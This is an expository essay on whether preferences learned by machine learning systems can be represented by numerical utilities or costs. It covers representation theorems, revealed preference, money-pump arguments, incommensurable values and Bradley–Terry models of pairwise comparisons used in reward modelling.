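# Whether learned preferences reduce to numerical utilities or cost functions

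## What it means for a number to represent a preference

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, choose or approve. Most of its methods assume that a single number underlies this evidence. Different fields call this number utility, reward, score or, with the sign reversed, cost. The learner estimates it and then acts to make it large, or small if it is a cost. This assumption raises three separate questions: whether such a number underlies people's preferences, whether the data can determine it, and whether a learner needs it at all.

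Suppose a clinician reads chest X-rays of patients who may have pneumonia and decides whether to treat each patient. A system that learns to assist her must get her priorities from some record. That record could be her decisions, stored as X-rays marked "treated" or "not treated"; her comparisons, in which she picks the better of two treatment plans for one patient; or a senior reviewer's approvals and rejections of decisions the system proposed.

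*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models all of these kinds of feedback in the same way: a person picks from a set of options, and the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward. For a comparison, the set is the two plans being compared. For a demonstration, meaning a recorded piece of behaviour, it is everything the person could have done instead. People praise and scold relative to what they expected, so the paper treats approval as a choice of the actual behaviour over the behaviour the reviewer expected. The model covers many kinds of feedback, but it assumes that a numerical reward exists, since the formula for every kind contains the same reward function.

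### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists start with a preference relation, which records which of any two options is at least as good as the other for a given chooser. If a clinician considers antibiotics at least as good as a second X-ray tomorrow, but not the reverse, she strictly prefers antibiotics. If she considers each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. The relation is complete if she can rank any two options. It is transitive if, whenever antibiotics are at least as good as a second X-ray and a second X-ray is at least as good as discharge, antibiotics are also at least as good as discharge.

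Preferences can fail to be complete or transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a ranking: those that more thought would close in exactly one way, those that a person could close in several ways, and those that nobody can close because the options' merits cannot be compared. Transitivity can fail when differences are very small. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. Someone who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups but may still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

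A log of behaviour can hide gaps in a person's preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, if a preference is nothing more than a disposition to choose, completeness is automatic, because the chooser has to choose something. The clinician must either treat or not treat, so her record looks complete even for patients about whom she had no settled view.

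A utility function assigns a higher number to the preferred of any two options, and the same number to both if the chooser is indifferent. For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever the preferences are complete and transitive. A cost function, also called a loss function, is a utility function with the sign reversed. Economists once explained preferences by the quantity of pleasure each option would bring. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such quantities, and after him economists treated preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of writing it down. Saying that a number represents the clinician's preferences therefore doesn't imply that she computes or feels it.

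How much the number means depends on its use. A patient might recover without treatment (best), recover after antibiotics with unpleasant side effects (middle) or develop a serious complication (worst). The scores (3, 2, 0), (3, 1, 0) and (1,000, 1, −5) all represent this order. If the clinician could simply pick an outcome, all three scales would lead to the same pick. A scale used this way is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters.

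Under risk, the order of the outcomes may not be enough to settle the choice. Suppose treating brings the middle outcome for certain, while withholding treatment brings the best or the worst with equal probability. If the best, middle and worst outcomes are scored 3, 2 and 0, withholding averages 1.5 and treating scores 2, so she should treat. If they are scored 3, 1 and 0, withholding still averages 1.5 but treating scores only 1, so she should withhold. The decision changes even though both scales rank the outcomes in the same order. Averaging makes sense only on an interval scale, where the ratios of differences are meaningful as well as the order.

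Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, built such a scale from preferences between gambles. The clinician compares getting the middle outcome for certain with a gamble between the best and the worst. As the chance of the best outcome rises, she reaches a point where she is indifferent, say at 3/4. If the scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the middle one must be at 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead, the middle outcome is at 4. On both scales the step from worst to middle is three times the step from middle to best. Any two utilities built this way for the same chooser satisfy u′ = a·u + b for some positive a; here u′ = 4u + 1.

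The construction assumes that the clinician judges a gamble by its average utility, which is true only if her preferences satisfy further axioms. The zero and unit of the utility scale are also arbitrary, so two clinicians may have the same utilities over these outcomes even if one finds a complication unbearable and the other merely regrettable. The numbers therefore cannot be used to compare how strongly different people feel about an outcome, which matters when a learner pools evidence from several people.

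### Three families of methods

In cost-sensitive learning, somebody supplies the costs at the start. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a table that lists the cost of each prediction under each true state of affairs. A program estimates the probability of each state, and the best prediction is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a false alarm (treating a healthy patient) costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and correct decisions cost nothing. For an X-ray with a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia, treating has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and not treating has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The clinician should treat, though the patient is probably healthy. Multiplying every entry by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to every entry, changes no decision, so the costs are again on an interval scale. It is easy to make mistakes in such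 a table. Elkan criticizes one that came with a German credit dataset, with a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing a defaulter. The two entries for refusals should be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the customer was, but the table uses a different baseline for each.

Treatment often runs over days, so one small table cannot describe it. In the usual formalism, a state is the situation at one moment (the patient's X-rays, temperature and drugs so far), and an action is what the clinician does in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to every step, and the return is the sum of those numbers, usually discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a reward of 1 received two days from now adds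 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to today's return.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function under which observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they noted that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Economists have studied a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust compare the two literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published real-world application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by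 16 to 24 per cent.

Preference-based learning fits scores to comparisons using log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. If reviewers choose plan A over plan B with probability 0.75, the odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3 and the log-odds are ln 3, about 1.10. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds equal the difference between the two plans' scores, so A scores about 1.10 higher than B. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.10 and 100, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats only the differences as identifiable. These differences measure how reliably people pick A over B, while distances on the gamble scale measure what risk they would run to get A, and the two need not agree.

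Developers train language models in this way, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Liu and colleagues reproduce one comparison in which a user asked who the South African president was and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, typically a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. They then adjust the language model towards responses with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. When many people supply the comparisons, the fitted score need not be any one person's utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the score as the product of an aggregation rule, which depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and which loss function they chose.

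### Existence, identification and need

The question of existence is whether any assignment of numbers to the options represents the preferences. If the clinician strictly prefers antibiotics to a second X-ray, a second X-ray to discharge, and discharge to antibiotics, no assignment does, because the number for antibiotics would have to be higher than itself.

Identification is the question of whether the data determine the number, assuming it exists, up to specified differences such as a change of zero and unit. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat for a heart attack, and whose preferences come down to how she weighs missed cases against false alarms. If the tests always showed who was ill, every sensible doctor would treat all the ill and no one else, however she weighed the two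 errors, so only decisions in uncertain cases reveal that weighing. More records do not help if they lack this kind of information. When two reward functions lead to the same expert behaviour, the data have the same distribution under both, and no estimator that uses those data alone can tell them apart (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

How precisely a learner must identify the reward function depends on what the learner is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) be whatever the user wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. The learner may then settle on the wrong reward function and still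 act correctly. Suppose that the clinician's record fits a cost ratio of 4 (a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm) and a cost ratio of 5 equally well. The clinician should treat when the probability of illness is above 20 per cent under the first ratio and above about 17 per cent under the second. If no patient's probability falls between these thresholds, both ratios lead to the same treatment for every patient.

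A learner may not need any such number. Imitation learning copies the clinician's rule from pairs of X-ray and decision and assumes nothing about what she maximises. Sometimes a choice requires even less. A person who knows that she prefers one of five objects to all the others can choose it without ranking the other four. Doing without the number becomes a problem when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which had varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show how car owners would respond to a large cut. Economists first estimated what the owners wanted, then simulated their response to tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

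Theorems and experiments provide different kinds of evidence on these questions. A theorem shows what follows from stated assumptions, such as that every preference relation of a certain sort has a utility, or that a certain sort of data cannot separate two reward functions. Whether any actual clinician meets the assumptions is an empirical question. To test such assumptions, researchers present options to people or language models and look for cycles and other violations. A clear violation is evidence against a utility for those choosers over those options, as the researchers described them. Finding no violations is weaker evidence in favor of one, because any experiment leaves most comparisons untested.

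Researchers can test how well a single score reproduces existing comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge the answers of two language models against each other. Loops, a pattern that no assignment of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models. Chance alone produces some looping, but 2,000 datasets simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model averaged only 2.5 per cent, and few reached the observed figure (p = 0.008). A single score therefore does not fully account for the votes, but it comes close, with a misfit of about 0.0013 bits per comparison, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin.

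Pooled data of this kind cannot settle whether a utility function exists for each individual, because three voters with transitive preferences can produce a majority cycle. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) offers a method for detecting a score-like component in comparisons, but warns that this component may explain little of the variation and that detecting it does not validate Bradley–Terry or any other link between scores and choices.

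Training experiments can help test whether a learner needs a numerical score. Researchers train one system with a fitted score and another without, then compare their behaviour. The result holds only for that learner and task, and it depends heavily on what counts as training without a score. Direct preference optimisation, one of the one-stage methods that Liu and colleagues survey, has no separate reward model, but its derivation still assumes that Bradley–Terry scores generated the comparisons. If it works, developers can avoid training a separate reward network, but this does not show that they can do without a numerical score. Good performance with a score also does not settle whether the people who supplied the data had a utility function, since a score fitted to an inconsistent clinician's record may still identify the right patients to treat.

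## Which preferences have a utility function

Complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options always have a utility function. One such function scores each option by the number of options it strictly beats. If the clinician ranks antibiotics above a second X-ray and a second X-ray above discharge, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Whenever she prefers x to y, x beats y and, by transitivity, everything that y beats, so x has a higher score. If she is indifferent between x and y, both beat the same options and have the same score. By completeness, every pair falls under one of these cases. No other preferences over a finite set have a utility function, because the order of numbers is complete and transitive.

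When an option can beat infinitely many others, counting the options it beats no longer separates it from the rest. If the options can still be numbered first, second, third and so on, an option can instead score 1/2ⁿ for beating the nth option, and its total never exceeds 1. The points on a line or a plane can't all be numbered this way, so preferences over continuously varying quantities, such as doses, need a further condition.

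In 1954 Gerard Debreu proved that continuity is enough. Preferences are continuous if they survive taking limits: when every option in a sequence is at least as good as x and the sequence converges to y, then y is at least as good as x too, and the same holds for "at most as good". Any complete, transitive and continuous preference relation over combinations of finitely many quantities has a utility function, and even a continuous one. (Debreu's first proof had a gap, which he closed in 1964.)

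The case of two quantities, where each option is a point in the plane, shows why a utility exists. Suppose the clinician prefers x to y. Every point is worse than x or better than y, because a point that is not worse than x must be better than y. Continuity makes both regions open, meaning they do not contain their edges, and two non-empty open regions cannot cover the plane without overlapping. The overlap is also open, so it contains a point whose coordinates are both fractions. Such points can be numbered, so each can be given a weight as before, and an option's score is the total weight of the fractional points it beats. Then x scores higher than y, because x beats the point between them and y does not.

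Some complete and transitive preferences are not continuous. Suppose the clinician compares treatments by the chance of survival and uses comfort, on a scale from 0 to 1, only to break exact ties. This order is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree. The clinician prefers a treatment with survival 0.9 + 1/n and comfort 0 to one with survival 0.9 and comfort 1, however large n is. But in the limit, the first treatment has survival 0.9 and comfort 0, and the clinician prefers the second.

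This order has no utility function. Suppose it had one, u(s, c), where s is survival and c is comfort. For each survival level s, u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0), so some rational number r(s) lies between them. For any higher survival level t, r(t) > u(t, 0) > u(s, 1) > r(s), so each survival level has a different rational number. But there are uncountably many survival levels and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

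*The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) showed that vectors of numbers, compared lexicographically, can represent such orderings. A single number is enough if the clinician's records give survival to only three decimal places. Then 2,000 × survival + comfort is a utility, because the smallest step in survival adds 2 and comfort can add at most 1. A learner working from rounded data would therefore never encounter Debreu's counterexample, but it would have to weight survival far more heavily than comfort.

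### Gambles

For decisions under risk, the average of the utilities must also rank gambles correctly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility with this property exists exactly when preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles. Continuity here means that if the clinician prefers A to B and B to C, she considers some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into both options doesn't change how she ranks them. For every C and every p above zero, she ranks A at least as high as B exactly when she ranks "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

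In the earlier example, she was indifferent between recovery with side effects and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. Add a fourth outcome, recovery after two weeks in hospital, and suppose she places it at 1/2 by the same method. She must choose between two plans. Plan A leads to side effects with probability 0.6 and to the hospital stay with probability 0.4. Plan B leads to the best outcome with probability 0.7 and to the worst with probability 0.3. Independence lets her replace each intermediate outcome in plan A with the gamble she finds equally good. Plan A then amounts to a 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65 chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. Plan B offers 0.7, so she should choose plan B. The utility of an outcome is its equivalent chance of the best outcome, so averaging the utilities in a plan, weighted by their probabilities,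 gives the plan's overall equivalent chance of the best outcome.

The same gambles show why only the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Let v be any other utility whose averages rank her gambles correctly. If an outcome has utility p on the first scale, she is indifferent between it and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and otherwise the worst, so v(outcome) = p·v(best) + (1 − p)·v(worst). This equals a·p + b, where a = v(best) − v(worst) is positive and b = v(worst).

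### Giving up one axiom at a time

Without transitivity, preferences can form a strict cycle, which no utility function can represent. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example in which each preference has a sensible reason. Three cups of coffee contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. A drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, so for health reasons she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste a difference of two lumps and has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one.

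Without completeness, a set of utilities can replace a single one. The chooser ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every utility in the set gives x at least as high a value as y. If two utilities rank x and y in opposite orders, she has no preference between them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* that such a set exists for a wide class of outcomes if the other axioms hold, and that it is unique in a well-defined sense. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests that the set may represent either a person who is unsure of her own future tastes or a decision maker made up of several people with one utility each.

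Suppose the clinician cannot choose between two scales, one that places side effects a third of the way from worst to best and another that places them two thirds of the way. Treating leads to side effects for certain, and withholding treatment gives an even chance of best or worst. Withholding ranks higher on the first scale (1/2 against 1/3) and treating ranks higher on the second (2/3 against 1/2), so she has no preference. If the chance of the best outcome rises to 0.6, withholding becomes more attractive, but the two scales still rank the options differently. Withholding ranks higher on both only when the chance exceeds 2/3.

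Philosophers use this pattern to detect incompleteness and call it the small-improvement argument. If the clinician had been indifferent at 1/2, then by transitivity she would have preferred the improved option after any improvement. She didn't, so she was not indifferent, and since she had no strict preference at 1/2 either, her preferences are incomplete. The argument assumes transitivity, which someone might reject instead of completeness. For example, a traveller might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston with a $1 fee, even though she prefers Boston without the fee to Boston with it. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which such patterns reveal incompleteness. They also conclude that the patterns need not be a problem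 for rational choice, and arguably are one only if the preferences are complete.

Melvin Hausner worked out what remains without continuity: vectors of expected utilities, compared lexicographically. Fishburn later gave a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one and either to sudden death, and who accepts no risk of death whatever for the second bar. Two numbers describe her: the probability of survival and, to break ties, the expected number of bars. One number cannot. If one bar scores 1, two bars score 2 and death scores −M, then two bars with a risk e of death average 2(1 − e) − eM. This exceeds 1 whenever e is below 1/(M + 2), so with M at a million she would accept a risk of just under one in a million. A large enough M does reproduce her refusals in any finite record, however, because the record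 contains a smallest risk. (Researchers also use ordered vectors for rewards in sequential problems.)

Maurice Allais found a pattern that violates independence. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If u(0), u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of the three prizes, the first preference requires

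u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0), which simplifies to 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

The second requires

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0), which simplifies to 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

No three numbers satisfy both. These people may still have a utility function over whole gambles, since the pattern is neither incomplete nor intransitive, but no set of scores for the prizes predicts their choices by averaging. This matters a lot for a learner, which can work out the value of a new gamble from the scores of the prizes only if averaging is correct.

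### When a record of purchases fits some utility

These theorems start from a full set of preferences, but a learner usually has only a finite list of choices. In 1967, Sydney Afriat determined which lists of purchases fit a utility. Each entry records the prices and what the shopper bought. A utility fits if every purchase scores at least as high as anything else the shopper could have bought for the same money. As *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) points out, without further assumptions every list fits a utility that gives everything the same score. Economists therefore require that every combination of goods has a better one close to it, which rules out such a utility.

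Suppose that in week 1 apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and the shopper buys one apple and two oranges for $5. In week 2 the prices are reversed, and she buys two apples and one orange, again for $5. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $4. In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and spent the remaining dollar on something extra, so she must strictly prefer the week 1 basket. By the same reasoning, her week 2 purchase means she must strictly prefer the week 2 basket, so no utility function fits both purchases.

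Suppose instead that she buys two apples and one orange in week 1, and one apple and two oranges in week 2. Each basket costs $4 when the other would have cost $5, so neither choice shows a preference between them. One utility function that fits these choices is the smaller of (apples + 2 × oranges) and (2 × apples + oranges). Both baskets score 4, and nothing she could have bought for $4 scores higher, because each week one of the two expressions equals a basket's cost.

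Afriat's theorem extends this reasoning to any finite number of purchases. One basket is revealed at least as good as another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. The record fits a utility if and only if no chain of such comparisons leads from a basket x to a basket y that she bought when x was strictly cheaper. Economists call this condition the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) give two short proofs of the theorem in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*. Philip Reny later showed that the condition is also necessary and sufficient for infinite records. The fitted utility then loses some of the properties it has in the finite case, as *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) notes.

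A utility is concave, roughly, if further units of a good add less and less to it. If any utility of the required kind fits a finite record of a shopper's purchases at fixed prices, a continuous, increasing and concave one fits too. The record therefore cannot show that her utility is not concave. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) concludes that the hypothesis of a concave utility has the same empirical content as the much looser hypothesis of any utility of the required kind. Some records would also pass the test for whether a utility fits, whatever the shopper bought. If one week's budget could buy everything the other week's could, with money to spare, every pair of purchases that uses up both budgets passes, and we learn nothing about the shopper from a pass.

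### The money pump

People who violate the axioms might have reason not to, and a system built to act for them might have reason to correct the violations. The best-known argument for this view is the money pump. In Gustafsson's version, a dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer because it pays more. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because of the prestige. If the dean charges $20 a swap, three swaps return her to the first contract with $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

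A candidate who knows what offers are coming can stop after the first swap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump for candidates who plan ahead. In a pump of this kind, the dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship, with no further offers, for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She reasons backwards from the last step, where she would take the assistant post. Refusing at the second step therefore means ending up as an assistant professor, so she would take the associate post. Refusing at the first step means ending up as an associate professor, and she prefers the full professorship even after paying the fee. She therefore pays the fee, although she could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing three times.

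Gustafsson argues that if she resolved to refuse every offer and stuck to her plan, she would be choosing against her own preference at the last offer. If she changed her preferences to suit the plan, he argues, she would be conceding that the old ones were at fault. Both arguments rely on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, not on offers already refused.

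The classic pump covers only strict cycles, as Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. It has no hold on the traveller who prefers Boston (A) to Boston with a $1 fee (B) but is indifferent between each of them and Austin (C). Gustafsson reaches her by way of gambles on three events, exactly one of which will happen:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
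| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in event 1 and equally good in the other two events, so she should prefer it. For the same reason, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the money pump works.

There is also a money pump for violations of independence. It works on someone with Allais's pattern of preferences if she would also take $1 million for certain over a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She starts with a ticket that has an 11 per cent chance of leading to that 10/11 chance, so her overall chance of $5 million is 10 per cent. If the ticket comes up, an exploiter will offer her $1 million in exchange for the 10/11 chance, and she knows that she will accept. Her ticket therefore amounts to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, which she likes less than a 10 per cent chance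 of $5 million. She will pay a fee in advance to prevent the offer, although she could keep the original gamble for free by declining it. For violations of continuity, Gustafsson finds only what he calls almost a money pump, in which the exploiter collects a fixed fee but must accept a tiny chance of having to hand something over in return.

The argument is weakest for completeness. Someone with no preference between an apple and an orange may swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for the apple minus a penny. But she need not make the second swap, so Gustafsson needs a longer series of offers and additional principles about caution. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) presents Thornley and Petersen's reply that such a person is safe if she never accepts anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the apple,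 so she will not take the apple minus a penny. Gustafsson objects that the lost apple is a sunk cost and should not influence her now. But the rule only decides between options that she does not rank, so she never has to act against a preference, and Gustafsson himself accepts that his main objection to sticking to plans does not apply here. The case for completeness then depends on separability, which someone with gaps in her preferences has little reason to accept.

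The representation theorems do not supply the missing argument either. They prove only that someone who violates the axioms does not rank gambles by expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) stresses that the representation theorems do not refer to exploitation or to strategies that leave an agent worse off for certain.

### Incommensurable values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that completeness often fails because people hold values with no common measure. They describe a person who can either stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to one with material security but no political freedoms. She may find that neither option is better, but that they are not equally good. A utility function has to rank them or score them equally, so they conclude that utilities are at best approximate representations of human preferences. In practice, a system with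 a complete utility function may steer people towards one career or form of society before they have formed any preference between the alternatives.

Defenders of utility can answer that if the emigrant's preferences satisfy the axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising a utility, even if she never weighs freedom and security on one scale. She does not need to have considered every pair of options in advance. Gustafsson compares preferences to a calculator, which can work out any sum without having stored them all.

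This answer works if the objection is only that people have many values, because someone with many values can still have a complete ranking. It does not help with the emigrant if she still has no preference after comparing the two countries carefully, because her preferences then violate the completeness axiom. Treating her as indifferent would also imply that a slightly higher salary abroad should settle the matter, and it may not. Stretching the "as if" description to cover any behaviour would make it empty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what a person did, and 0 to everything else, fits every possible record of behaviour, including that of an agent that does nothing.

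They suggest vectors of rewards or intervals of utility instead, which let a system recognise a hard choice and leave it to the person. They also accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a narrow task, so a utility function limited to that task can represent their preferences. This may well be true of the clinician reading X-rays, even if she could not rank two countries to live in. More broadly, they propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to the systems' social roles, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that such norms can also conflict incommensurably.

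The theorems don't show whether anyone satisfies the axioms, and some axioms are much easier to test than others. Three choices can reveal a strict cycle, and two can reveal Allais's pattern, which many people show. No finite list of choices can refute continuity, because a large enough finite penalty explains the candy-lover's refusals as well as an infinite one. Completeness is hard to test because people who are forced to choose will pick an option even when they can't rank the options. Slightly improving one option reveals this only if the person's preferences are transitive.

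## When one score can reproduce noisy pairwise comparisons

Afriat's theorem applies to a shopper who follows one utility without error. Annotators, who compare a language model's responses for its developers, are less consistent. One may pick response A over response B today and B over A tomorrow, and two may disagree about the same pair. A learner therefore has to model how often people choose A over B. A score can do this strictly, by matching every probability, or loosely, by ranking A above B whenever most people choose A.

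### Scores from noisy utilities

The Bradley–Terry model follows from assuming that each response has a fixed utility, and that the annotator perceives this utility plus a random error and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. The errors must be independent across responses and have a Gumbel distribution, meaning that an error is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

To see why this works, let ε be such an error. The quantity e^(−ε) is greater than t exactly when ε is below −ln t, which has probability exp(−t). A random alarm that rings on average once a minute has the same distribution of waiting times. If a response has utility u, then e^(−(u+ε)) is the waiting time for an alarm that rings e^u times a minute on average. A higher total means a shorter wait, so the annotator picks the response whose alarm rings first. At any moment the two alarms' chances of ringing next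 are in the ratio of their rates, so

P(A over B) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)).

The odds are e^(u_A − u_B), and the log-odds are u_A − u_B. This is the Bradley–Terry model.

Other error distributions give other models. Normally distributed errors, for example, give the Thurstone–Mosteller model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model with random quality scores. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) point out that log-odds exactly equal differences in utility under Bradley–Terry, but only approximate them when the noise has a similar but not identical shape. Suppose A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and the difference between two errors is normal with standard deviation 1. Annotators then choose A over B, and B over C, 84.1 per cent of the time, and A over C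 97.7 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76. Under Bradley–Terry the third would have to be the sum of the other two, 3.34, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit these choices exactly, even though a utility generated all of them.

### The cycle-sum condition

Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds of choosing A over B, so that ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B). Exact Bradley–Terry scores s must satisfy ℓ(A, B) = s(A) − s(B) for every pair that people have compared. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds then add up to

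(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0.

The same cancellation happens around any loop, so exact scores require every cycle sum to be zero.

Zero cycle sums are also enough, provided that the comparisons connect all the responses and no probability is 0 or 1. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves this by adding log-odds along paths. One response is the starting point and gets the score 0. A tree of comparisons links every other response to it by a single route, and each response's score is the sum of the log-odds along its route to the starting point. These scores reproduce every comparison in the tree by construction. Any remaining comparison, say of X with Y, closes a loop with the route through the tree from Y back to X. The log-odds along that route add up to s(Y) − s(X) and the whole loop adds up to zero, so ℓ(X, Y) = s(X) − s(Y). The only free choice is the score of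 the starting point, so any two sets of exact scores differ by a constant.

Suppose annotators choose A over B with probability 3/4 and B over C with probability 2/3. The odds are 3 and 2, so if score differences equal log-odds and C scores 0, B scores ln 2 = 0.69 and A scores ln 6 = 1.79. These scores imply that annotators choose A over C with odds of 6, or 86 per cent of the time. If they do so only 75 per cent of the time, the log-odds around the cycle sum to ln 3 + ln 2 − ln 3 = 0.69 instead of 0, and no scores match all three probabilities, even though majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C.

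Scores for n responses can be set using n − 1 comparisons that link them in a tree, and only the remaining comparisons can contradict those scores. The Chatbot Arena votes mentioned earlier cover 74 pairs of 32 models, so 31 pairs are enough to set the scores and the other 43 can be used to test them. Some datasets contain no loops, such as HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released for training assistants and which compares two alternative final responses to each conversation. Within a single conversation, scores can fit the data whichever response people chose. A conflict can appear only when the developer assumes that scores in different conversations are related.

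Checking loops of three is enough if people have compared every pair, because comparisons across the middle of a longer loop cut it into triangles. If some pairs are missing, it may not be enough. For example, if people have compared only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there is no triangle to check, but the sum around all four may still differ from zero. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split any set of comparisons into the closest set of score differences and a cyclic remainder. They then split the remainder into a part that comes from triangles and a part that appears only in longer loops. When most of the remainder comes from triangles, a score may still be reliable on a coarse scale. In their example, gourmets reach no consensus on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles,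 but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

### Agreeing with every majority

A developer who only wants the better response to score higher can set a weaker requirement. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require a score to rank A above B whenever more than half of annotators prefer A. If there are no ties, such a score exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out a score, just as it does for an individual's preferences. Without a cycle, the majority preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then C cannot beat A, so A beats C), and each response can again be scored by the number of others it beats.

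Annotators with consistent preferences can produce a cycle when their choices are combined. Suppose three annotators rank three responses from best to worst, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator has a utility function, but no single score agrees with all three majorities. The log-odds for each pair is ln 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 ln 2, about 2.08. Because the three responses are in symmetrical positions, a Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split is two to one.

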